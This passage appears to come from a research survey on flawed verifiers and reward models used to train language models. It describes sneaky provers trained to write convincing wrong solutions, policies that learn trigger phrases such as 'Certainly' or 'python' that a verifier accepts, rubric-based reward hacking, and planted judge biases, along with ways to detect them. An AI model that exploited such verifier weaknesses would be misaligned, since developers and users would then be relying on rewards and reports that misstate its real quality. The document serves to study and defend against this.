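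The comparison between different models is less certain. A strong model's mistakes are probably on the harder problems, where errors are difficult to spot however the model writes. A strong model also makes very few mistakes. If it gets 95% of 200 questions right, its ten wrong answers have to be split between two of the four groups.

Language models did most of the rating. In a small study, 19 students were 83.6% accurate without a justification and 80.9% accurate with one, a difference that chance could easily explain.

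Rewriting the justifications in a clearer style did not reliably help. In maths, comparing a solution with other attempts at the same problem and marking where they disagreed raised the measure by 0.02 to 0.08. For factual questions, the same comparison did not help consistently, but having a stronger model check each claim did. Both methods that helped add information that the original justification lacked.

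### Prover-verifier games

If a fixed verifier has weaknesses, one defence is to train a model to find them and then train the verifier on what it finds. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, did this with grade-school maths problems, building on a 2021 proposal for simpler yes-or-no tasks. The "prover" is a policy that writes solutions in one of two roles, which its prompt assigns at random. In the helpful role it should write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in the sneaky role it should write incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts. Each round has four steps:

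1. The prover writes solutions to one half of the problems, and the answer key labels each as correct or incorrect.
2. A much smaller verifier learns to score the correct solutions above the incorrect ones.
3. The prover trains in both roles on the other half of the problems, with a reward that depends on the verifier's score and the answer key.
4. The new solutions join those from earlier rounds, and the next verifier trains on the mixture.

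In the version that worked best, the prover writes a group of solutions to a problem, and the training procedure subtracts the group's average score from each solution's score. Suppose a solution scores 0.8 above the average. In the helpful role, the prover gets +0.8 if the solution is correct and −0.8 if it is not. In the sneaky role, the signs are reversed. Any solution at or below the average gets −1, so correctness affects the reward only when a solution is more convincing than the group's average.

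Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that puts correctness (or, for the sneaky role, incorrectness) first, but it worked less well. They suspect the two roles soon developed distinct styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

The verifiers became harder to fool over the rounds. The researchers attacked them by training separate sneaky provers, and these provers needed more and more training to succeed. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's training compute. A verifier with a thousandth of the compute remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until the fifth round. The researchers acknowledge that their attacks are far from a complete test.

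The gains partly carried over to people. As the rounds went on, contractors with 45 seconds per solution judged the helpful prover's work more accurately and the sneaky prover's work less accurately, although the second result comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed. They also trained a prover for correctness alone. Its solutions became largely unintelligible, but it was more accurate than the helpful prover, by about 80% to 60% according to *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026). Kirchner and colleagues call the helpful prover's lower accuracy a legibility tax.

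Kim and Lee try to avoid the loss by dividing the work between two models. A solver first trains only to get the right answer and then stays fixed. A translator rewrites the solver's solutions so that a small verifier can check them. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's answer. In its sneaky role, it sees the correct answer and has to argue convincingly for a different one.

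The solver was right on 57.0% of test problems and the faithful translator on 56.9%, while the researchers' own version of the older design was right on 22.3%. This gap is much larger than in the original study, so their version may have been unusually weak. One reason they suggest is that its prover could not reason privately before writing its proof. They also did not test whether people find the translations easier to check, although that was the goal.

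### What could replace the answer key

Both designs depend on known answers. Kirchner and colleagues use the answer key to label the verifier's training data and to set the prover's reward in both roles. The decoupled game can check faithfulness without the key, by comparing the translator's answer with the solver's. But it still needs the key to train the solver, label the verifier's data, define success for the sneaky translator, and determine whether a convincing faithful translation earns a reward or a penalty. Kirchner and colleagues leave problems without known answers to future work.

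It is unclear what the sneaky role should argue for when a question is contested. If 60% of doctors would restart the patient's blood thinner now and the answer key follows the majority, every good argument for waiting a month counts as deception. The verifier would learn to reject sound reasoning for the minority view, and would get better at rejecting it with further rounds of training.

Response sets, in which doctors mark every recommendation they find reasonable, could replace the single correct answer. The helpful prover could then defend either restarting now or waiting a month, while the sneaky prover would have to defend something almost no doctor finds reasonable, such as doubling the dose. This would keep the verifier from penalizing the minority view but would not train it to detect a dishonest argument for a reasonable recommendation.

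A key for arguments could do that. Experts would mark whether an argument misreports the patient's notes, invents a trial result or leaves out a serious risk, and the sneaky prover would earn its reward for getting such a fault past the verifier. Doctors who disagree about the treatment might still agree that an argument misquotes the notes. They would find it harder to agree on omissions, because they disagree partly about how much a missing risk matters. A rubric could list the faults to look for, but a policy can learn to exploit a rubric too. None of the prover-verifier studies described here has tested either replacement. The labels would also be noisy, since physicians disagreed about some steps even in MedPRMBench, where every question had a stored answer.

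## Training runs in which a model learns from a flawed verifier

A flawed verifier can ruin training, as it did for Huang and colleagues and in *Reward Under Attack*, but some policies learn almost as much from one as from a perfect verifier. The outcome depends more on whether the policy can learn to cause the verifier's mistakes than on how often the verifier is wrong.

### Flipped test results in a coding task

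*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) makes the strongest case that training tolerates verifier errors. The researchers trained small open models, mainly Qwen3 8B, on 374 basic Python exercises from MBPP. Each exercise has three tests, and the reward for a program is the share of tests it passes. During training, they flipped some of the results from pass to fail or fail to pass. They then scored the trained model on 90 other exercises using the true results.

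The model writes 16 programs for each exercise, and each program gets three test results, which makes a grid of 48. Plesner and colleagues flipped results in four ways: each one independently, all three for one program, all 16 for one test, or the whole grid. The table shows the best scores when each result had a 10% chance of being wrong. Before training, Qwen3 8B scored 0.487 and GLM4 9B scored 0.609.

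| Results that flip together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None (true results) | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| The whole grid | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test, all programs | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| One program, all tests | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| Single results | 0.854 | 0.875 |

The researchers tested whole-grid flips most thoroughly, with three to six runs at each rate. Qwen3 8B's score, averaged over two late checkpoints, stayed within one percentage point of clean training at flip rates up to 20% and was two points lower at 30%. Its best score fell by 8 points at 40% and 30 points at 50%. The small losses are uncertain, since the confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

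Whole-grid flips do little harm because they reverse every comparison within a group. If this happens 20% of the time, training pushes the model the right way in 80% of groups and the opposite way in 20%, which leaves 60% of the original signal. Flips of single programs are more disruptive, although the average error rate is the same. Late in training, the model often solves an exercise in all 16 attempts. The correct rewards are then all equal, so the model has nothing to learn from the group, and flipping the whole grid keeps them equal. If each program flips independently 10% of the time, at least one of the 16 gets the wrong reward in 81% of such groups. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so a correct program gets a large penalty if it is the only one of the 16 marked as a failure. This probably explains some of the gap in the table.

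The most reassuring figures therefore come from experiments with the least realistic errors. A checker that rejects an answer for ending in a full stop misjudges that answer without affecting the verdicts on the rest of the group. A wrong answer key does affect a whole group, but it produces the same wrong verdicts every time the question comes up, whereas Plesner and colleagues drew new flips each time. They acknowledge that their experiments do not model persistent blind spots.

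In a more realistic test, a language model read each program and predicted which tests it would pass. With Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge, Qwen3 8B reached 0.871, not far below the 0.900 of clean training. With the much smaller Qwen3 4B as the judge, Qwen3 8B peaked at 0.704 early in training and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's rewards kept rising. Both judges recognized more than 90% of the passes, but the smaller one was wrong more often when it predicted a pass. Each judge was used in only one run, so the comparison can't show which difference between the judges mattered.

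Plesner and colleagues also varied the false positive and false negative rates separately, again with errors that affected a whole group of programs. A false positive passed every program in the group and a false negative failed every one, so either error left the model with nothing to compare. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment therefore cannot show which error is worse. Rad and colleagues' coding runs, which Gupta and Joshi summarize, provide some evidence that false positives are worse. At J = 0.3, the final score was 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 for clean training.

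Outside coding, Plesner and colleagues tried only GPQA, the graduate-level science questions. Accuracy was 54.0% before training, 60.0% after clean training and 60.3% after training with 30% of groups flipped. Clean training added only six points and each setting had a single run, so this is weak evidence about science questions.

### Noise correction in maths training

Developers may be able to correct for verifier errors instead of tolerating them. Cai and colleagues tested the two corrections from their theory by training small models on maths problems. When they added random verifier errors, with a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 20%, each correction brought accuracy close to the level reached without the added errors.

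They then tried the forward correction, which needs only the false negative rate, with a real rule-based checker. TinyV, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, rechecked a random sample of the answers that the rules had rejected. The share it overturned gave a running estimate of the false negative rate. The table shows average percentage accuracy on six maths benchmarks. "Appeals" refers to training in which TinyV's rechecks changed the rewards but the researchers applied no correction.

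| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.3 | 45.2 | 12.6 | 25.2 |
| Rules | 31.6 | 50.8 | 15.9 | 41.1 |
| Language-model judge | 27.0 | 49.6 | 8.7 | 29.6 |
| Rules and appeals | 30.1 | 51.2 | 14.1 | 39.3 |
| Rules and appeals, corrected | 33.7 | 53.2 | 17.3 | 43.1 |

The correction gave the best result for every model, 1.4 to 2.4 points above the rules alone. Appeals without the correction did worse than the rules for three of the four models. This is surprising because the appeals should have removed false negatives, but TinyV may also have overturned some correct rejections. Rewards from a language-model judge alone were worse than the rules every time and left Llama-3.2-3B less accurate than before training.

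It is less clear why the correction helps, since in theory it leaves the average update unchanged. The corrected runs also skip GRPO's usual normalization, so they differ from the others in two ways. A run with raw verdicts and no normalization would show how much of the gain comes from the correction.

The same doubt applies to their test of errors that depend on an answer's format. The false positive rate was 20% for all formats. The false negative rate was 5% for standard formats and 45% for others, such as decimals, and the same answer always got the same verdict. J was positive for both kinds of format, at 0.75 and 0.35, so the theory of random errors predicts slower learning. Instead, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B fell from 20.3% to 17.6% in uncorrected training. With the two corrections it reached 31.2% and 31.9%, although both corrections assume constant error rates. Either consistent errors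 do more harm than the theory predicts, or something in the uncorrected set-up, perhaps the normalization, made training unstable.

### Errors that a policy can reproduce

Error rates can mislead, as the earlier example of a stock phrase that guarantees acceptance shows. Suppose this is the verifier's only flaw, the policy is right half the time, and the phrase appears in 1% of its right answers and 1% of its wrong ones. The false positive rate is then only 1% and J is 0.99, but answers with the phrase get an average reward of 1 instead of 0.5, so training makes the phrase more common. A verifier that flips 20% of its verdicts at random has a J of only 0.6, yet the policy can raise its average reward only by being right more often.

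A low starting frequency does little to stop a phrase that fools the verifier from spreading. Suppose each round of training multiplies the odds that an answer contains the phrase by 1.1. The phrase then appears in half of all answers after about 48 rounds if it starts at 1%, and after about 97 if it starts at 0.01%. Rarity delays the problem but prevents it only if the phrase never turns up in the samples or the policy gets good at the task first. Getting good at the task helps because the extra reward for the phrase is one minus the policy's accuracy without it, which shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1 as accuracy rises from 50% to 90%.

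Egashira and colleagues (2026) tested such errors in arithmetic tasks, according to Gupta and Joshi. With a correct verifier, the policy reached an accuracy of 85.6%. Accuracy fell to 0.6% when the verifier also accepted any answer containing the word "python", and levelled off at 64.3% when it instead accepted any answer opening with "Certainly". Across triggers, the loss of accuracy followed the product of the two quantities that J leaves out, the trigger's starting frequency and its extra reward. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half of the time, because the extra reward was too small.

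The difference between "Certainly" and "python" makes sense if only "python" replaces the worked solution. A policy can write "Certainly" and still solve the problem. Once every answer begins that way, J is zero, so accuracy stays roughly where it was. If answers containing "python" tend to give code instead of a worked result, making them more common also removes the arithmetic.

Occasional access to a correct verifier helped only partly. With a correct verifier at every tenth step, training that would otherwise have plateaued was only delayed. Preventing a collapse required a correct verifier at every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

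A verifier can also make systematic errors that the policy cannot trigger. Zhu and Kang (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong answers that the model itself had produced. Gupta and Joshi report that this lowered the average score on five maths benchmarks by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong, and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Zhu and Kang's paper, *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studies a different kind of error from Plesner and colleagues' paper, although the two titles seem to contradict each other. A wrong reference favours the same wrong answer every time, whereas new random flips tend to cancel out.

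### Gains from random rewards

Surprisingly, a model trained entirely on wrong reference answers ends up less than ten points behind one trained on correct answers. Some models seem to improve whatever the reward. Gupta and Joshi report that in *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 points from correct rewards. Models from the Llama and OLMo2 families gained little or got worse.

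Researchers disagree about what caused the gains. The paper attributes them to clipping, GRPO's limit on update size, which it says amplifies habits the model already has, in this case reasoning in the style of computer code. Other researchers suspect that the model saw the benchmark during its original training. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, and on a fresh benchmark only correct rewards gave stable gains. A third group also found gains in some models outside the Qwen family. It argues that the effect of clipping is too small to explain the gains and attributes them to the strength of the starting model.

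This dispute makes claims of tolerance harder to assess. A verifier that produced a gain of 25 points in the same set-up would look nearly as good as a perfect one, but random rewards would have produced 21.4 of those points. A fair test would count only the improvement over a run with random rewards.

Plesner and colleagues' runs with 50% whole-grid flips come close to such a baseline. Half of the grids are inverted, so the test results carry no information on average, but Qwen3 8B's score still rose from 0.487 to 0.599. This may be because the researchers never flipped a fixed penalty for answers without a properly marked block of code, so the model could still learn to finish its program and present it correctly. Clean training raised the score to 0.900, so most of that gain depended on the test results.

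### Rewards from a rubric

In training with a rubric, a language model decides whether a reply meets each criterion, and the reward combines these decisions. Some criteria describe things the reply should do and have positive weights, while others describe faults and have negative weights. The formula used by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, is

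reward = (weights of desired criteria met + weights of faults avoided) / (sum of all weights),

where the minus signs of the faults are ignored. Here is an invented rubric for advice to the patient recovering from a bleed:

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Explains both the risk of a stroke and the risk of another bleed | 5 | Met |
| Recommends checking her kidney function | 3 | Not met |
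| Invents a trial result | −2 | Not met |

The reply earns 5 points for the explanation and 2 for inventing nothing, so its reward is 7/10, or 0.7. An empty reply would earn 0.2 because it also invents nothing. If the verifier wrongly credits the first reply with the kidney check, perhaps because that reply mentions "routine blood tests", its reward rises to 1.

The rubric has no item on whether the patient should restart her blood thinner, so a doctor who would restart it now and one who would wait a month can both earn full marks. The developer doesn't have to force a yes or no on the contested question, but still has to decide which other items to include.

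### Wrongly credited criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. They trained it twice in each subject, once with GPT-4o-mini as a weak verifier and once with GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. A panel of three frontier models not used in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the replies by the same rubrics.

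Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of the medical criteria. It wrongly credited 10.3% and wrongly rejected 6.8%. These are shares of all criteria, not the usual false positive and false negative rates, so the share of unmet criteria that it credited must have been higher than 10.3%. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on 92.1%.

To follow what the policy was learning, the researchers compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart, looking only at criteria that the verifier credited at the later checkpoint but not at the earlier one. They counted a credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected the criterion. With the weak verifier, the weighted share of wrong credits rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.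 For larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the medical share again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The share of credits that were wrong could have risen from 39% to 65% without the policy getting better at exploiting the verifier. If 39 wrong and 61 right credits at one checkpoint became 39 wrong and 21 right at a later one, the share would rise to 65% because real progress had slowed. But the rest of the evidence points to a problem. The weak verifier's reward kept climbing after the panel's had levelled off. On HealthBench, which uses physician-written rubrics, the policy's score peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its earlier gain. The policy trained with the strong verifier finished at 0.316. Training with the weak verifier still improved the policy on this measure, but the developer would have done better to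 stop early.

Another language model sorted 53,447 wrong credits from the four runs into three kinds:

- Partial satisfaction (36.0%): the criterion has several parts and the reply covers only some of them, such as the risk of a stroke without the risk of a bleed.
- Implied content (34.6%): the verifier credits something the reply never states. It might accept "discuss this with your doctor" as a warning about bleeding.
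- Loose matching (29.4%): the reply is on the right topic but makes a different claim, such as recommending a liver test instead of a kidney test.

The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same and barely changed during training. The verifiers' instructions already said to credit a criterion only if the reply met every part of it, so repeating that rule is unlikely to solve the problem. Splitting compound criteria into separate ones might do more to stop verifiers from crediting criteria that a reply only partly met, but the researchers did not test this.

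Grading every criterion with a panel of three frontier models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a cheaper way to decide when to stop training. They sample replies from the current policy while it can see the rubric, then calculate how much less likely it is to write those replies without the rubric. As this gap shrinks, the policy is learning to meet the rubric without seeing it. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest reward. The weak verifiers' own rewards kept rising almost to the end, so they did not show when to stop.

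### Higher rubric scores for worse replies

With the strong verifier in medicine, most new credits were legitimate by the panel's standard. Mahmoud and colleagues then had the same three frontier models compare the trained policy's replies with the original model's. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged without one.

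A better verifier can't close this gap, because the rubric left out much of what the judges cared about. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Its replies became almost three times as long and contained more false claims. In a sample of the rubrics, about 90% of the weight went to things a reply should contain, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Less than 9% went to criteria that required checking whether a claim was true or whether the reply avoided something. After training, the policy met 42.5% of the criteria for what a reply should contain, up from 27.6%, but its score on the criteria for truth and avoidance fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

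This evidence is correlational, as the researchers acknowledge. They could test the explanation by training with more weight on accuracy and brevity. Writing a complete list of faults would be harder, since a reply can be misleading or padded in more ways than anyone is likely to foresee.

The 78.4% also depends on the rubric-free judges' prompt, which instructed them to pay special attention to factual errors and to rank a long list with several mistakes below a short, accurate reply. That is a sensible standard for medical advice, but it counts against the kind of reply the rubrics rewarded. On HealthBench's rubrics, the trained policy scored higher than the original model, about 0.32 compared with 0.23. The two results are compatible because a longer reply can cover more of what physicians want and still contain more errors and padding.

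The panel is also made up of language models, which is another weakness. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the panel members and both verifiers with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each subject, using a measure on which 100 is perfect agreement. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, the strong verifier scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, and the weak verifier scored 76.3 and 74.5. By this test the panel is no more accurate than the strong verifier, so when they disagree, it is unclear which is wrong. The 15% to 28% of credits counted as "wrong" under the strong verifier may therefore include many that experts would accept. Requiring all three panel members to reject a criterion makes the count more cautious, but all three can still make the same mistake.

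Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Liu and colleagues (2026) in which policies trained with reasoning judges learned to produce answers that also misled the stronger judge, which was used only to evaluate them. Mahmoud and colleagues' results with the weak verifier are more reliable because that verifier also ranks lower on the expert labels.

### Biases planted in a judge

When a rubric score rises, researchers usually do not know which flaw the policy has found, or when. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by building a known flaw into the reward. One judge scored each reply by its rubric. A second judge added a bonus of 0.5 if the reply had a chosen feature: certain words, a phrase of blessing, self-praise or a particular layout. They recorded the two scores separately to see when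 the bonus began to drive the total.

They trained Qwen3-4B with each of the four features on both an instruction-following dataset and HealthBench. The policy exploited six of the eight resulting planted biases, starting between steps 68 and 478. It never exploited the blessings in the instruction-following task or the layout in HealthBench, perhaps because replies with those features were too rare at the start of training.

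Wang and colleagues (not the team behind *Math-Shepherd*) attribute the timing to the feature's relationship with successful replies. For the first 60 steps, they divided the odds that a successful reply had the feature by the odds that an unsuccessful one did. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in successful replies.

| Dataset | Feature | Odds ratio | Exploitation begins |
|---|---|---|---|
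| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| Instructions | Layout | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |

Within each dataset, a higher ratio goes with earlier exploitation. If a feature is common in good replies, training for quality makes it more frequent even before the bonus matters. With only three features per dataset, though, the predicted order would appear in both datasets by chance about 1 time in 36. The result also doesn't account for how common each feature was at the start, which mattered in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic tasks.

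Once the policy had found a bias, it usually exploited it quickly. The planted layout was an exception, and Qwen3-4B produced it only 66% of the time when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A policy's limited ability can therefore slow exploitation, but a more capable model may not be slowed in this way.

The damage varied widely. On HealthBench, ordinary training raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4. The policy still reached 44.4 with the bonus for certain words, but fell to 36.1 with the bonus for self-praise. Scores on a general benchmark of chat quality changed much less, perhaps because the model that grades it gives higher scores to the same style. A developer who checked only that benchmark could have missed the decline.

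Wang and colleagues also built an agent to find when exploitation began, using the training log but without access to the planted bias or the separate rewards. It looked for features that became more common between early and late replies. The best version detected all six cases and was off by an average of 20 steps. A monitor that judged each step's replies on their own missed three, which suggests that a bias is easier to spot as a change over time than in any single reply. However, the planted biases were simple and came one at a time, while a real judge may have many overlapping ones.

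### Models, seeds and tasks

Accuracy on a fixed test only roughly predicts how useful a verifier will be in training. Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify is far more accurate than math-verify as a classifier but improved a trained policy by only 0.8 points. Training runs can also show whether and when the policy starts exploiting the verifier, and how much ability the policy loses.

The training runs so far cover a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Most tasks were mathematical, and the trained policies rarely had more than 32 billion parameters. Results can depend heavily on the model family. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of questions were inverted, and 75.9% when none were. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were inverted.

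The coding and maths studies defined success by tests or stored answers, and Mahmoud and colleagues' panel gave one verdict on each criterion. None of these training runs used answers on which experts had recorded their disagreement, so they can't show whether a policy trained on contested items learns to represent both sides or just repeats the view its verifier scores higher.

Repeating a run can matter as much as changing the model. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment with a language-model judge in which 5 of 10 otherwise identical runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to return an empty answer. At that rate, a single run has an even chance of missing the problem, and three runs have a one-in-eight chance of all missing it. Several of the main findings on flawed verifiers, including Plesner and colleagues' comparison of judges and Mahmoud and colleagues' four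 rubric runs, rest on one run per setting, largely because repeating runs takes so much compute. One of those rubric runs took 16 GPUs about a day and a half, or 576 GPU-hours, so running each of the four settings five times would take more than 11,000 GPU-hours.

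## How to design an evaluation that exposes these failures

Most of the studies so far have tested one kind of difficulty at a time. A developer who wants to know how a verifier will behave outside maths has to test several kinds together and report the results for each one separately, because a single average can make two very different verifiers look the same.

### Two verifiers with the same accuracy

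In this invented example, a developer tests verifiers A and B on 1,000 answers. Of these, 800 are keyed items, which a reliable answer key marks right or wrong. Another 150 are contested items, each accepted by 60% of raters. The last 50 are wrong answers written to mislead a verifier.

| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts on keyed items | 760 (95%) | 736 (92%) |
| Score given to each contested item | 0.95 | 0.6 |
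| Misleading wrong answers accepted | 30 (60%) | 5 (10%) |
| Pooled accuracy against majority labels | 93.0% | 93.1% |
| Squared error on contested items | 0.36 | 0.24 |

Both verifiers accept all 150 contested items, which matches the majority label every time. A therefore gives 760 + 150 + 20 = 930 correct verdicts and B gives 736 + 150 + 45 = 931. The pooled totals differ by only one, although A accepts six times as many misleading answers as B.

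The squared error compares each score with the verdict of a randomly chosen rater, which is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection:

A: 0.6 × (1 − 0.95)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.95)² ≈ 0.36

B: 0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24.

No score can bring the error below 0.24 on these items, because the raters are split 60–40. A's error is higher because it treats the items as nearly settled.

A may be the better choice for marking exam answers, but it would be dangerous as a training reward, because a policy could learn to write answers like the 30 that A accepted.

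The example has two weaknesses that a real evaluation should avoid. All the misleading answers are wrong, so a verifier that rejected everything would score perfectly on them. Since every contested item has the same 60–40 split, B could also get its low error by always answering 0.6. A real contested set needs items with many different splits, mixed in with keyed items so that the verifier has to tell them apart.

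### Four sets of items in each subject

Comparing maths exam questions with disputed medical advice changes the subject and the type of difficulty at once. If a verifier does worse on the medical advice, the developer can't tell which change was responsible. The solution is to build the same four sets in every subject:

| Set | Maths example | Medical example |
|---|---|---|
| Keyed | A sum with a checked answer | A drug dose calculated from body weight |
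| Contested | Whether a proof gives enough detail for full marks | Whether to restart a blood thinner now |
| Low-signal | A long proof with one subtle gap | A diagnosis from notes that lack the deciding test |
| Misleading | The proof that 2 = 1 | A recommendation that cites an invented trial |

If a maths-trained verifier judges drug doses as well as it judges sums but does badly on contested items in both subjects, then disagreement is causing its errors, and medical training alone is unlikely to fix them.

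A developer can make low-signal items by removing evidence from keyed ones. For example, removing the deciding blood test from a patient's notes turns a keyed diagnosis into a low-signal item whose correct label is still known. Because nothing else changes, any difference in the verifier's verdicts comes from the missing evidence.

For long answers, the developer can vary how easy an error is to find. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) placed a single error at different points in responses of different lengths. The accuracy of generative reward models depended on both the error's position and the response's length, while discriminative models were less sensitive to length.

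Each misleading answer needs two controls, a plain version of the same error and a correct answer written in the same persuasive style. If verifier A accepts 30 of the 50 misleading answers and 29 of the plain versions, it misses most of these errors even when they are stated plainly, and the persuasive style does little harm. If it accepts only five of the plain versions, the style explains most of the failures. A verifier that rejects the misleading answers because of their style will also reject the persuasive correct answers.

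People should label all these answers without knowing who wrote them. In *PReMISE* (2026), human raters looked at 25 high-scoring responses from a model that was trying to exploit a judge, and the majority found six of them genuinely good. Labelling every response from an attacker "incorrect" would have counted six correct acceptances as false positives.

### Labels from keys and from experts

The keyed set is useful only if the key is right. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 faults that the researchers found in their own verifier for a set of coding tasks. Of these, 24 made the verifier reject correct work and two made it accept incorrect work. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model.

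One of their warning signs was that several independently written programs agreed with one another but disagreed with the answer key. They also note that running the reference program through the checker proves little if that program produced the reference answers. Testing the checker on equivalent rewrites of the stored answers would catch some of the remaining faults.

A blinded audit can then estimate how many faults remain. In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026), two annotators judged 200 cases, one valid and one invalid from each sampled task. They agreed on 96% before discussing their differences, and the final verdicts matched 98% of the original labels. The verifier accepted two invalid cases and rejected two valid ones, a rate of 2% for each error. With about 100 cases of each kind, the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6%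 to 7%.

Each contested item needs verdicts from several experts, who should give both a forced choice and a response set. Guerdan and colleagues also distinguish the response set a rater would give after careful thought from the one the rater actually gives. Asking the same experts again later would help estimate that difference.

It also helps to ask about the parts of a decision separately. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 language models compare pairs of responses overall and on 87 attributes, such as clarity and detail. After excluding two models with a strong bias toward one position, they found that two judges that preferred different responses overall still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. Seven people showed a similar pattern on 21 selected cases, with 57.6% agreement on overall preference and 92.8% on attributes.

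Doctors who disagree about restarting the blood thinner may likewise agree on the risks and differ only in how they weigh them. In that case, more medical evidence would not settle the disagreement. But although average agreement in *JudgeProfile* is high, it is lower on some important attributes. When judges preferred different responses, they agreed on factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that a split verdict reflects a difference in values.

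### Verifiers that differ in one respect

Earlier comparisons often changed the starting model along with the training subject. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the starting model can matter. On maths, its reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Instruct outperformed those built on 70-billion-parameter Llama and Tulu models.

A cleaner comparison would use one starting model, one training procedure and the same number of examples to train four verifiers:

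- one on maths answers with labels from a key
- one on medical answers with labels from a key
- one on contested medical answers with majority labels
- one on the same contested answers with the share of experts who accept each

The two verifiers trained on keyed answers differ only in subject, and the two trained on contested answers differ only in label type. The developer should also prompt the untrained starting model as a judge, to see what the training added. The developer should train each verifier several times, because a single lucky run could look like the effect of a better subject or label.

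### A measure for each set

For keyed and misleading items, the developer should report both the false positive rate and the false negative rate. Many papers report only a combined figure such as F1, the harmonic mean of the share of accepted answers that are right and the share of right answers that the verifier accepts. F1 depends heavily on the proportion of test answers that are right.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) presents a group of datasets in which experts located the errors in long solutions. It reports a best F1 of 0.937 on medical exam solutions and 0.936 on sentences about surgery. Only 62 of the 222 exam solutions are correct, so a verifier that accepted everything would score 0.44. Among the surgery sentences, 1,245 of 1,813 are correct, so accepting everything would score 0.81. The two best scores are nearly equal, but the surgery score is a much smaller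 improvement over accepting everything.

An evaluation should also count failures to give a verdict. *VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark for checking programs that language models write, includes crashes and time-outs in the total but gives no credit for them. Its main measure is 100 times J, and it reports the false positive rate on deliberate attacks separately.

For contested items, squared error against individual ratings works well even with few raters per item, because the average over many items is still accurate. Estimating the lowest possible error requires at least two raters per item. As with forecasts, this minimum is q(1 − q) if a share q of raters accept an item. Two random raters disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), so half the observed rate of disagreement estimates the minimum. In the invented example, pairs of raters disagree 48% of the time, so the minimum is 0.24. B reaches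 it, and A exceeds it by about 0.12.

Correlation with expert scores is a weaker test. *PLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of practical legal tasks, had three legal experts grade each response in a pilot study and chose the judge model whose scores correlated best with theirs. But if experts give three memos 4, 6 and 8 points and a judge gives them 1, 2 and 3, the correlation is perfect even though the judge is far too harsh.

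For low-signal items, the developer should let the verifier abstain and plot its accuracy at each level of abstention. Suppose a verifier is right on 60% of forecasts when it has to judge all of them, on 70% when it skips the half it is least sure about, and on 80% when it judges only the tenth it is most sure about. Its confidence is informative, and a user can decide how much coverage to give up for higher accuracy. If accuracy stays at 60% at every level, its confidence doesn't help the user choose which judgments to trust.

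### How many items are enough

To estimate a rate p to within a margin m, with the usual 95% confidence, the developer needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m².

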